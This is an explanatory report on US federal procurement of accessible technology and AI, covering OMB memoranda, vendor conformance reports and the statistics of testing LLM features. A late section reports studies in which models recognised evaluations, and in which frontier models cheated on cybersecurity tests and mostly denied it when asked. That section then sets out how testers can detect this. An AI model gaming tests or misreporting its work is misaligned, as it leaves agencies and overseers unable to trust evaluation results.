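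The "best meets" exception may soon matter more because it applies to commercial products, and the White House lists an April 2026 OMB memorandum on buying more of them.

### What an AI solicitation must contain

For AI, the nearest equivalent to these solicitation rules is OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It was still in force in July 2026, when the White House list had no replacement for it and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) treated it as current.

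Before the solicitation, a team from several offices lists the system's risks and foreseeable uses and makes a first judgement on whether any use is "high-impact", OMB's term for AI that heavily influences decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. When practicable, the solicitation must disclose that judgement. It must also list the documentation the agency will need from vendors if a high-impact use is likely. OMB has since required agencies to request more documents, including the developer's own account of its training and test results, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

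The solicitation must include terms on intellectual property and the use of government data. The contract must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. In the solicitation, the agency should generally also ask for protection against lock-in, such as clear pricing and a way to move data and models to another supplier.

OMB's M-25-22 also requires agencies to test proposed systems before award as far as practicable. Their contracts must let them evaluate the system regularly, using data that the vendor can't see. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA has added its own AI contract language, in effect since 19 October 2026.

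For the benefits agency's claims-flagging tool, all this would produce a solicitation that warns bidders of a probable high-impact use and asks for enough information to assess it, but sets no maximum false positive rate. An official buying a website can copy the contrast requirement from the Section 508 standards, whereas OMB encourages agencies buying AI to base purchases on results and define their own measures. Defining a good measure takes expertise that many agencies lack. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that some officials had difficulty finding technical experts even to evaluate proposals. OMB told GSA to build a collection of AI purchasing tools, possibly including standard clauses, but only for executive branch agencies.

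### High-impact AI and its waivers

The companion memorandum, OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI, whether they bought it, built it or got it free. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a person approves the decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits and detecting fraud against government services. This memorandum was also on the July 2026 list with no replacement.

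The claims-flagging tool would probably qualify if a flag stopped someone's payments. If it only sorted claims for staff who would review them all anyway, the agency could argue that it does not qualify.

OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before using a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must stop any use that doesn't comply.

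These are mostly process rules, and OMB sets no pass mark for the tests. The impact assessment only has to be finished before deployment, which may be months after the agency has signed the contract and lost much of its bargaining power. FAS, a science-policy group, found that agencies and vendors struggled under the earlier guidance to tell when in a purchase to do these assessments. An agency would do better to finish as much of the assessment as it can before it awards the contract.

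An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

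On paper, OMB's system for recording waivers is much better than the one for Section 508 exceptions, which can sit in a contract file that nobody outside the purchase reads. OMB also has no equivalent of the "best meets" exception, so an agency can't grant a waiver just because every vendor's product fails. But OMB does not require an agency that waives a practice to offer affected people a substitute, whereas an agency that uses a Section 508 exception must give them another means of access. A good AI rule would combine OMB's public record with Section 508's duty to provide an alternative.

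Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices without a waiver. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of users or months for these pilots. An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, as long as it documents and publishes that decision.

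Federal hiring shows how much discretion this leaves. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring belongs in the category that needs more risk management. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to support applicant evaluation probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That advice can be consistent with the definition if the AI only assists the people making the decision. But much federal AI could be described as support, and a score that a busy recruiter rarely questions may determine who gets an interview.

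### AI that arrives without a solicitation

Rules about solicitations have no effect when a government acquires AI without issuing one. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from local government. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments. They found that AI often skipped competitive solicitation or contract negotiation.

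Price was one reason, because cities let employees buy items below a price threshold on a government card without a formal process. The theory is that small purchases carry little risk, but a free or low-cost AI service falls below the threshold even if an employee enters residents' personal information into it. One technology director described a colleague's free transcription tool that had no proper means of obtaining consent to collect data. Cities acquired other systems as donations or through "piggyback" contracts, in which a city adopts terms that another government has already negotiated. Cities often accepted the vendor's terms unchanged when they acquired AI in these ways.

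Some cities had partly closed the gap. One sent even donated products through a central review. Three had a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools, although in some cities the reviewers still learned of a product only after a formal solicitation began. Johnson and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and studied mostly larger cities, so their study shows how cities acquire AI without the usual checks but can't be used to estimate what share of AI is acquired that way.

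State purchasing has a similar pattern. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that more than four in five state AI contracts in one national collection came through a single cooperative purchasing program. States also acquire AI by renewing older technology contracts that now include AI features.

There is less evidence on federal agencies. GAO reported that their use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and it distinguished agency-directed approaches from vendor-driven ones. There seems to be no federal count of the AI that agencies got through free trials, card purchases or software updates.

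The clearest federal case is OneGov, a GSA program that offered agencies ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants for a dollar or less per agency. GSA negotiates these deals centrally, so an agency that accepts one may never write a solicitation, where it would state its own requirements. The steepest discounts were due to end on 30 September 2026, and FedScoop reported that experts worried employees would depend on the tools by then. That month, GSA announced a 27-month follow-on agreement with OpenAI, with a 50 percent discount and charges based on use.

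AI features added to existing software are even harder to catch. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Agencies decide whether a product is excluded by considering whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. The exclusion spares them from running an AI procurement whenever they renew office software, but the same word processor could later gain a feature that summarises claimants' medical evidence. For systems that M-25-22 covers, OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

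Section 508 has a firmer rule for changes. Technology from before January 2018 can stay under the old accessibility standards until someone alters it. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, if a change affects the user interface or how people get information, the altered part must meet the current standards. A comparable AI rule would require a new decision on whether the AI is high-impact whenever a new feature starts to inform decisions about people, even if the feature came in a free update.

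## Asking vendors to state how far their products conform

After an agency issues a solicitation, each bidder must state how far its product meets the requirements. For accessibility, vendors usually do this by completing the VPAT to produce an accessibility conformance report (ACR). AI vendors have no form that is as widely accepted. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to ask vendors of large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to prompts, for a set of documents, but vendors don't have to state in them whether the product meets any particular requirement.

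### How a vendor fills in the form

According to DeLancey's *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (2015), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, built the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT) around the Section 508 checkpoints. Federal buyers have also used a modified version, the Government Product Accessibility Template. Vendors can report partial conformance on a VPAT, which makes it more informative than the compliance labels that regulators had expected in 2001.

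ITI still maintains the form. The accessibility consultant Adrian Roselli gives the current version as 2.5, from April 2025 (*How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)*). It has separate editions for the Section 508 standards, WCAG 2.2 and the European standard EN 301 549, and an international edition that covers all three. A federal agency needs the Section 508 or the international edition, because a report on WCAG alone would omit the hardware requirements and the functional performance criteria.

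On the first page the vendor gives the product's name and version, the report date, a contact, any notes, and the methods it used to evaluate the product. Tables follow, with a row for each criterion. The vendor enters a rating in the second cell of the row and explains it in the third. WebAIM's *Making VPATs and ACRs More Effective in Procurement* gives the definitions of the five ratings:

- **Supports:** the product has at least one way of meeting the criterion "without known defects", or provides equivalent access by other means.
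- **Partially Supports:** some of the product's functions don't meet the criterion.
- **Does Not Support:** most of its functions don't meet the criterion.
- **Not Applicable:** the criterion isn't relevant to the product.
- **Not Evaluated:** the vendor hasn't checked the product against the criterion.

These definitions are broad. A vendor that has barely tested its product knows of few defects, so it can enter "Supports" in good faith. "Partially Supports" could mean that one icon lacks a label or that nearly half of the product is unusable with a screen reader. A buyer can only tell which it is from the vendor's remarks.

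### A weak entry and a useful one

Suppose two vendors of case-management software report on WCAG criterion 1.1.1, the rule on text alternatives for images. Both entries are invented.

| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Supports | Partially Supports |
| Remarks | Images have alternative text where appropriate. | All buttons and icons have text alternatives. Four charts in the supervisors' monthly report have none. We checked every screen of version 6.2 with the NVDA screen reader. Version 6.4, due in March, will add a description and a data table for each chart. |

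Vendor 2 gave itself the lower rating, but its entry is much better. The benefits agency could confirm the problem in a few minutes by opening the monthly report. It could also work out which supervisors would be affected and arrange to send them the figures in another form until March. The agency would have to look for images throughout the product to check Vendor 1's claim.

An agency that only counted the "Supports" ratings would prefer Vendor 1, and vendors would soon learn to write entries like Vendor 1's. WebAIM suggests a scoring system that avoids this. The buyer gives each row up to four points, with more for more thorough evidence that the product conforms, so a bare "Supports" would earn little.

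Some real entries are no better than Vendor 1's. In one report DeLancey read, the vendor claimed to let users skip repeated navigation links because its pages could be bookmarked. Another vendor wrote that its forms "should" work with assistive technology but did not indicate that anyone had tested them.

### What to check before relying on a report

Much of the vetting requires no technical knowledge. Suppose a bidder offers the benefits agency version 7 of its software but sends an ACR for version 5, dated 20 months ago. That report would fail two checks in Massachusetts' *Accessibility Conformance Report Review*, a checklist for state buyers, because it covers the wrong version and is more than 12 months old. WebAIM advises the buyer to ask which changes since the report affect accessibility. The date matters even more for cloud software, which often has no version number and may change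 every week.

The buyer should next find out which parts of the product the vendor examined. The case-management system has one interface for staff and another for claimants, and Massachusetts wants a separate report for each. Roselli reads the notes on the first page closely because vendors sometimes use them to exclude whole features from the report.

Vendors quite often enter only "general product knowledge" in the box for evaluation methods, which could mean that nobody tested anything. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts also fails reports that rely on an automated scan alone. A good entry names the browsers, operating systems and assistive technologies used in testing. WebAIM sees testing by people with disabilities as a sign that a vendor is ahead of its competitors.

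Advice differs somewhat on who should write the report. Roselli advises buyers to "be very wary" if the author is the vendor, and to research any consultancy they don't recognise. Massachusetts accepts reports by the vendor's own staff if they have accessibility expertise, and tells buyers to ask for the author's name, title and experience. The Massachusetts rule seems more workable for a federal agency, since most of the reports it receives will come from vendors.

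Finally, the buyer reads the remarks. Every row should have some, including rows marked "Supports" or "Not Applicable". The remarks should show that the author understood the criterion, which pasting in the wording of the standard doesn't do.

Massachusetts requires vendors to report against WCAG 2.1 or 2.2, and a report that covers only WCAG 2.0 or the Section 508 standards fails the state's checklist. The state could therefore reject a report that covers everything a federal agency requires.

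Not all agencies give accessibility this much attention when they compare bids. In GSA's assessment for fiscal year 2025, 42 percent said they almost always consider Section 508 in their technical evaluations, and 25 percent said they rarely or never do. Even agencies that read vendors' reports closely will mainly catch the careless ones, and could still accept a recent, detailed report that is wrong.

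### How often the reports are wrong

Western Kentucky University's library began reviewing the accessibility of its research databases and other online products in 2013, and asked the vendors for VPATs. Only one vendor had published its VPAT online. Nine more sent theirs within a week, but one took nine months and another had sent nothing after ten months. The vendors' customer service staff often didn't know where to look for the document.

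DeLancey compared 17 completed VPATs with the results of an automated scan. The scan covered three pages of each product: the main page, the first page of results from a simple search, and the full text of an article. Under the standards then in force, each VPAT had 16 entries, and the scan could check 189 of the 272 total. In 37 cases it found a defect where the vendor had claimed full compliance or had said the requirement didn't apply, so 19.6 percent of the checked entries were wrong. Sixteen of the 17 VPATs had at least one such error. DeLancey confirmed every defect by hand, so false alarms shouldn't have inflated the count.

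Claims of full compliance were wrong more often than the overall rate of 19.6 percent, because the 189 entries include those in which the vendor admitted a problem, and DeLancey didn't count any of those as errors. Nine vendors claimed full compliance on text alternatives for images, but the scan found images without them in six of the nine products. Twelve vendors made the same claim about their online forms, but at most one of the 17 products had forms with no defects.

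Nobody tested the 83 entries that the program couldn't assess, and three pages are a small part of a large database. If all 83 entries were correct, the error rate would be 37 out of 272, or 13.6 percent. DeLancey thought that checking them would more likely have raised the rate above 19.6 percent.

An error in a report may not mean a serious barrier. Many of the defects were missing titles on frames (separate panels within a page) that held social media buttons or the vendor's own advertisements, which a blind student could do without. Others were missing labels on search boxes and log-in fields, which could stop a student from using the product at all.

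Vendors probably made more of the errors through ignorance than dishonesty. They admitted to plenty of failures, and almost half of the 13 with multimedia content said it didn't comply at all. When the library questioned one vendor about image maps it had overlooked in its VPAT, the vendor apologised and promised to correct the report and the product. DeLancey also cites a 2007 survey in which 11 of 12 database vendors rated their own accessibility highly, though fewer than half had tested their products with disabled users.

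The study covers 17 products in a single market, and both the standards and the VPAT have changed since, so 19.6 percent is not an estimate for the software that federal agencies buy today. The 2025 assessment is more recent but doesn't measure how many claims are false. In it, agencies called vendors' reports inconsistent or unreliable, and GSA added that the claims remain difficult to validate and that agencies have little shared guidance for doing so.

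### A shared repository

DeLancey pointed out that having every library test the same databases would be wasteful, and proposed an open repository of vendors' reports and test results. Federal agencies have the same problem, since many buy the same office software.

GSA is building something similar, called the ACR Repository. When it wrote its 2025 assessment, GSA had finished a beta version and moved it to a staging environment, the last step before release. GSA intends the repository to store, validate and share ACRs across agencies, but the first release will only help agencies list and find them.

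GSA plans to align the repository with OpenACR, a machine-readable format for the reports. If each rating and remark has its own labelled field, software can compare them. An official could search for every case-management product whose vendor claims full keyboard access, or see which ratings a vendor changed between two versions, both of which are impractical with PDFs.

A repository that holds only vendors' claims would spread the inaccurate ones as easily as the accurate ones. It would be more useful if agencies also recorded their own test results. The benefits agency could then learn that another agency had already failed to upload a document using the keyboard, and a vendor would know that if one customer discovered a false "Supports", all the others could see it.

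### What agencies must ask of LLM vendors

On 11 December 2025 the director of OMB told agencies to include two "Unbiased AI Principles" in the terms of every new solicitation or order for an LLM (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The memorandum, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires an LLM to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

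Agencies must obtain enough information from the vendor to decide whether the model complies. At a minimum, they have to request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which is a developer's summary of the essential facts about its model, product or data;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
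- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought gives public use of the LLM as a possible reason. The optional disclosures include what the developer did in training to make answers factual, the standing instructions (system prompts) that shape the model's replies, and the kinds of output that its filters block. The agency can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer modified the model to comply with another government's rules. It can request the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, benchmark scores, tools for controlling the model, and, if the vendor didn't develop the model, an account of any changes the vendor made to it.

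One of the suggested bias tests uses "prompt pairs". A tester might ask a model to write a speech praising a Republican senator's record and then one praising a Democrat's, and compare the results. If the model writes one speech but refuses to write the other, or fills it with caveats, the tester has evidence of bias. With enough pairs, a vendor could report the difference as a number.

But bias tests are on the optional list. A vendor could supply all four required items without mentioning political neutrality, because OMB doesn't require the card to cover it, and the usage policy, tutorial and inbox don't show how the model answers political questions. OMB also doesn't set a score that a model must reach to count as neutral. Part of the second principle concerns what developers intended, which no test of a model's answers can establish. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid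 to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular LLM, and calls the guidance "relatively limited". That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, although contracts must also include terms on complying with the principles.

The memorandum is also broader in that agencies must request information about an LLM even when it is one component of other software. A vendor that adds another company's LLM to its case-management system would therefore have to answer questions about a model it may know little about. Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy LLMs through resellers and integrators, and that what these companies can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Under the memorandum, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns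 in training.

The rules don't cover national security systems, models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, or AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. They expire after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. This gives vendors less reason to invest in reporting than they had with the VPAT, because the Section 508 standards behind it lasted far longer.

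### How agencies have carried out the memorandum

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Interior Department acted early. In *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a memo signed in January, McInerny and Brandon (2026) told contracting officers to require enough information from LLM vendors to judge compliance, and referred them to OMB's list for details. They also asked evaluators to test AI products before award wherever feasible.

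The Energy Department's letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), followed on 8 May, two months after the deadline. It supplies a complete contract clause that demands considerably more than OMB's minimum. The vendor must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, including prompt pairs where feasible, and give the government a summary of the results on request. OMB had left bias testing to each agency's discretion. The vendor must also check every year that the system still complies, and give written notice before any material change likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its answers.

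The Department of Energy also tells its officials to include minimum accuracy thresholds in solicitations, but lets them choose the figures. Its letter is narrower than OMB's memorandum. It applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, so it might not cover an LLM feature in a case-management system. The letter also excludes, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

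The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote five clauses of its own for AI purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, the limit for small purchases. HUD (2026) posted the documents in May, with signatures from 23 April. According to HUD, the clauses require contractors to disclose all the AI they use in their products or in performing the contract, the characteristics of the models, and the sources of their training data.

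HUD's *AI Technical Requirements* call for far more detail, including a full list of the outside models and tools a product depends on. For features such as fraud detection, where real examples are rare, vendors must report accuracy on artificial datasets of only 100 to 500 labelled cases and analyse the errors. This is closer to a product test than anything on OMB's minimum list, though HUD doesn't specify a passing score. Small vendors may struggle to supply all this information.

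The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance consists of three templates: a memo in which the office that needs the product selects the disclosures to request, wording for the solicitation, and wording for the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to its own purchase and level of risk.

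Because of this flexibility, a company that sells one model to OMB, the Energy Department and HUD has to prepare different evidence for each. OMB defines neutrality partly by the developer's intentions. Under the Energy Department's clause, the question is whether the system systematically favours or disfavours any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. HUD wants fairness measures broken down by protected characteristics such as race or sex. With a VPAT, the company could complete one report and send it to every customer, which is why DeLancey's library chose that form.

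### Other forms for AI suppliers

The idea of a common form for AI predates these rules. In 2018 IBM researchers proposed that suppliers of AI services publish "FactSheets" on matters such as a service's purpose, performance, safety and security. They modelled the proposal on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries. More recently the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments, wrote an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete when they sell to public agencies.

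California is considering new certifications in which companies would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards". In an executive order of 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting (Newsom, 2026). The recommendations were due on 28 July, by Baker Botts' calculation in *California publishes executive order on AI*. The certifications would cover subjects including preventing the distribution of illegal content, and Ticong (2026), in *Newsom Orders Stricter AI Safeguards for California State Contracts*, also lists privacy, civil rights and bias.

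The order itself doesn't require vendors to certify anything. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* notes that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. Such a certification would also describe the company's policies rather than how its product performs.

### One row of an AI conformance report

A more useful form would copy the VPAT's basic unit, a row in which the vendor states how far one product meets one requirement. Suppose the benefits agency wants an LLM feature that summarises claimants' medical evidence for staff, and decides that no more than 2 percent of summaries may contain a statement that the claimant's file doesn't support. The second column below shows how a careful vendor might respond, with invented figures. The third shows what the agency could expect from a model or system card, based on Vought's account of what such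 cards often contain.

| | Entry in the conformance report | What a card usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Unsupported statements in at most 2% of summaries | Nothing, since the developer doesn't know the agency's limit |
| Claim | Partly met: within the limit overall, but not for files with handwritten notes | A general account of the model |
| Version | Summary feature 3.1, with the underlying model's release and the system prompt identified | The developer's model, but not the product another vendor built on it |
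| Test | Two reviewers compared 1,000 summaries with the files, which they drew at random from closed claims | General benchmarks |
| Result | 14 summaries with unsupported statements (1.4%) | Benchmark scores |
| Known failures | 9 of the 14 came from the 120 files with handwritten notes; not tested on files in Spanish | General risks and the steps taken to reduce them |

A card is still useful because it could reveal a weakness that the vendor of the finished product had missed, and its summary of the model's training might help explain the errors. But the agency can't work out from a high score on a general benchmark how often the feature will invent a diagnosis.

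The row also shows why an AI vendor has to report more than a rating. The overall error rate of 1.4 percent is within the limit, but the rate is 7.5 percent (9 out of 120) in files with handwritten notes and about 0.6 percent in the other 880. Knowing this, the agency could buy the feature and have staff summarise the files with handwritten notes.

Sample size also matters, because the true error rate could be above the 2 percent limit even when the measured rate is below it. With 14 errors in 1,000 summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate) runs from about 0.8 to 2.3 percent. At the same error rate, the vendor would need a sample a little more than twice as large to bring the whole range under 2 percent.

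The result applies only to the version that the vendor tested. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the error rate could rise or fall even if the screens that staff see stay the same. The Department of Energy's clause would entitle the agency to notice of such a material change and to a new check once a year. For a feature that staff use to decide claims, the agency should ask for a new test each time the model changes. With only a yearly check, staff could rely for months on test results for a model they no longer use.

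## Testing what is bought

A detailed vendor report shows an agency where a product may have problems, but the agency has to test the product to learn whether the report is accurate. Accessibility testers have fairly settled methods, though federal agencies apply them to only a small part of their software. Testing an AI model is harder, because the same input can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next.

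### Scans and manual checks

An automated scan is a program that compares a page's code with a set of rules. In seconds it can find an image with no text alternative, a form field with no label, or normal-size grey text with a contrast ratio of 4.48, just below the 4.5 minimum. It can check thousands of pages overnight, and again after every release. But it can't judge meaning, so it passes a bar chart described only as "chart".

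Estimates of how much a scan catches vary with the method of counting. In DeLancey's study of library databases, the program could assess 69 percent of the entries in vendors' reports, though it may have missed some defects even in those. Deque's *Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* (2021) states that automated tests found about 57 percent of the individual defects in a large set of audits. Deque makes a widely used scanner, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. Counting individual defects also favours scanners, because easily detected ones, such as low contrast, recur on many pages. A scanner can fully check a much smaller share of the WCAG criteria.

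A manual tester tries to use the product without a mouse. On the benefits agency's upload page, the tester would press Tab to reach the upload button, check that the screen shows which control is active, and open and exit the file list. The tester would then repeat the task with a screen reader and listen for a message that the upload had succeeded. A scan might report no errors on this page even if the screen reader doesn't announce that message and a blind claimant never learns that the file arrived.

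According to GSA, the most common defects on agencies' most-viewed web pages concern text alternatives, page structure, contrast, the purpose of links, and whether assistive technology can identify controls. Finding these defects requires both automated scans and human review. A scan can measure most contrast and find many unlabelled controls, but a person usually has to decide whether a link's wording explains where it leads.

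### Getting testers to agree

The results of manual testing depend on the tester. *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) reports a study in which 25 experienced evaluators independently audited four web pages against WCAG 2.0. The evaluators agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time on average, and almost never reached the researchers' 80 percent threshold for reliability. Pooling the results of two experts worked best, but still caught at most 76 percent of the true problems. Four pages is a small sample, but the study suggests that an agency shouldn't reject a product on one person's judgement of a borderline criterion.

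The Department of Homeland Security developed its Trusted Tester method to make manual test results repeatable. Testers follow written steps for each requirement. To check an image, for example, they use a free inspection tool to display the name a screen reader would speak, then compare it with the image's purpose. The department certifies people who complete its training and pass an exam, so one agency can reasonably rely on another's results. The method covers web content and works mainly by inspecting code. It could therefore pass a correctly coded control that a popular screen reader mishandles.

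Agencies that use other methods can compare them with shared test baselines, which exist for web pages and electronic documents. A baseline lists the checks a complete testing process should include and leaves the choice of tools to the agency. An agency might find, for example, that its process never checks whether keyboard users can leave a pop-up window. GSA and the Access Board have drafted baselines for software and hardware, but were still refining them in March 2026. GSA is also developing test cases that would show whether an agency's web testing process covers the baseline.

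### Trials with disabled users

In a usability trial, people with disabilities try to complete real tasks, which can reveal barriers that no WCAG criterion describes. For example, a claimant might find every control on the upload page and still not understand which medical records the agency wants. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story*, had 32 blind people use 16 websites and recorded 1,383 problems. WCAG 2.0 criteria covered about half of those problems.

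Trials have limits too. A blind participant won't notice missing captions, and an expert screen reader user may work around a defect that would stop a beginner. A trial covers only the tasks that participants attempt, so an agency can't use it to show that a product meets every criterion. The agency would do best to scan everything, manually test the main tasks, and then invite users to try those tasks before the design is too expensive to change.

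### How much agencies test

In the assessment for fiscal year 2025, only 30 percent of agencies told GSA they almost always verify that technology delivered under a contract conforms to Section 508. Another 23 percent do so sometimes, and about a quarter do so rarely or never. But 48 percent almost always put the requirements in their solicitations, which means many agencies ask for accessibility and don't consistently check whether they received it.

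Practice also varies by type of technology. According to GSA's *Findings* on testing, 72 percent of agencies have a standard test process for electronic documents and 70 percent have one for public web pages, but 52 percent have one for software and 30 percent for hardware. Whatever the technology, few agencies hold trials with disabled users before release. The share that do ranges from 12 percent for documents to 17 percent for public web pages, and is 15 percent for software.

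GSA also asked agencies how much technology they own, what share of it they tested in the past year, and what share of the tested technology fully conformed. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all their technology that agencies tested in the past year and found to fully conform.

| | Estimated total | Tested | Fully conforming, of those tested | Shown to conform, of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
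| Public web pages | 1,675,226 | 37% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal web pages | 4,701 | 53% | 65% | 34% |
| Electronic documents | 4,602,276 | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Hardware | 1,762,155 | 4% | 83% | 3.3% |
| Software | 47,104 | 5% | 47% | 2.4% |

Agencies tested 5 percent of the 47,104 software titles, or about 2,355, and found no defects in 47 percent of those. That is about 1,107 titles, or 2.4 percent of the stock. Because GSA rounds its percentages, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.6 percent. Agencies found defects in about 2.7 percent of the stock and didn't test the remaining 95 percent, some of which probably conforms.

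The totals are rough. Only 27 of the 60 agencies supplied software data, and 45 percent of agencies couldn't estimate how much software they have. The count of internal web pages looks implausibly low for the 30 agencies that reported it. The data is self-reported, and in the previous year's assessment GSA found at least one validation failure in the data from 182 of 245 reporting bodies, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*.

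GSA found that agencies with stronger testing practices tended to report better conformance, while stronger purchasing practices made no meaningful difference. Part of the link between testing and conformance comes from the scoring, so it doesn't by itself show that testing makes technology accessible. An agency that doesn't track its test results for a type of technology gets a zero for conformance there, whatever the quality of its products.

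The evidence on fixing defects is a little more encouraging. About 70 percent of agencies set no deadlines for repairs, but 80 to 90 percent of those that do say they usually meet them. These agencies may simply be better organised than the rest, but their answers suggest that many defects can be fixed once someone has found them and has a deadline.

### Who does the testing

Agencies reported the equivalent of 230 full-time workers supporting their Section 508 programs, 120 of them federal employees and 110 contractors. If those workers were responsible for all the software in the table, each would have about 205 titles, along with some 27,000 public web pages and documents. They also train colleagues and help write contracts, among other duties.

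Components of larger agencies reported another 187 workers. Adding the two figures would probably count some people twice, because a parent agency may have included its components' staff in its own total.

The component figure is also doubtful. GSA gives it as 113 federal employees and 74 contractors, but those are exactly the numbers of components that answered the two questions. Multiplying them by GSA's reported averages (2.1 federal employees and 3.7 contractors per component) gives about 511 workers. In the agency figures, the reported average of 3.3 federal employees is below the reported minimum of 4. These problems suggest that the government doesn't have a reliable count of its accessibility staff.

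### Why an AI model is harder to test

If the upload button works with a keyboard today, it should work tomorrow unless someone changes the software. The LLM feature that summarises medical evidence is less predictable, because LLMs usually generate text partly at random. It could summarise a file correctly for one employee, then include a made-up diagnosis when another opens the same file. One good summary is therefore weak evidence that the feature is reliable, and the agency has to estimate how often it fails.

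The range of possible inputs makes testing more work. A tester can list every control on a web page, but claimants' files may contain any mixture of handwriting, abbreviations, foreign languages and contradictory opinions from doctors. The agency can test only a sample, and the result applies only to files like those in the sample. The result also goes out of date if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

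A model may even behave differently because it detects the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model rated a test as more likely to be a test than a real conversation 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and people did better still. Those models are now old, and the experiment measured only recognition, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle behave more carefully during it than in real use.

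A model can also pass a test by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to examine how a model reached its result, since neither the score nor the model's own explanation is enough. For the summarising feature, the benefits agency could test the model on ordinary closed claims with nothing to mark them as a test, then keep checking a sample of summaries after launch. A higher failure rate in real use would suggest that the test was too easy or that the model had treated it differently.

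### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose the agency wants evidence that fewer than 1 percent of summaries contain an invented diagnosis. It needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of 1 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through without a failure:

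0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time, the agency must check 299 summaries and find no failures. A system that fails 1 percent of the time or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the agency must check 2,995 summaries with no failures. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a close approximation, here 300 and 3,000.

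If reviewers find one invented diagnosis, the total number of trials needed to support the 1 percent limit rises to about 473. The agency should set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because a vendor that can keep retesting will eventually get a clean run.

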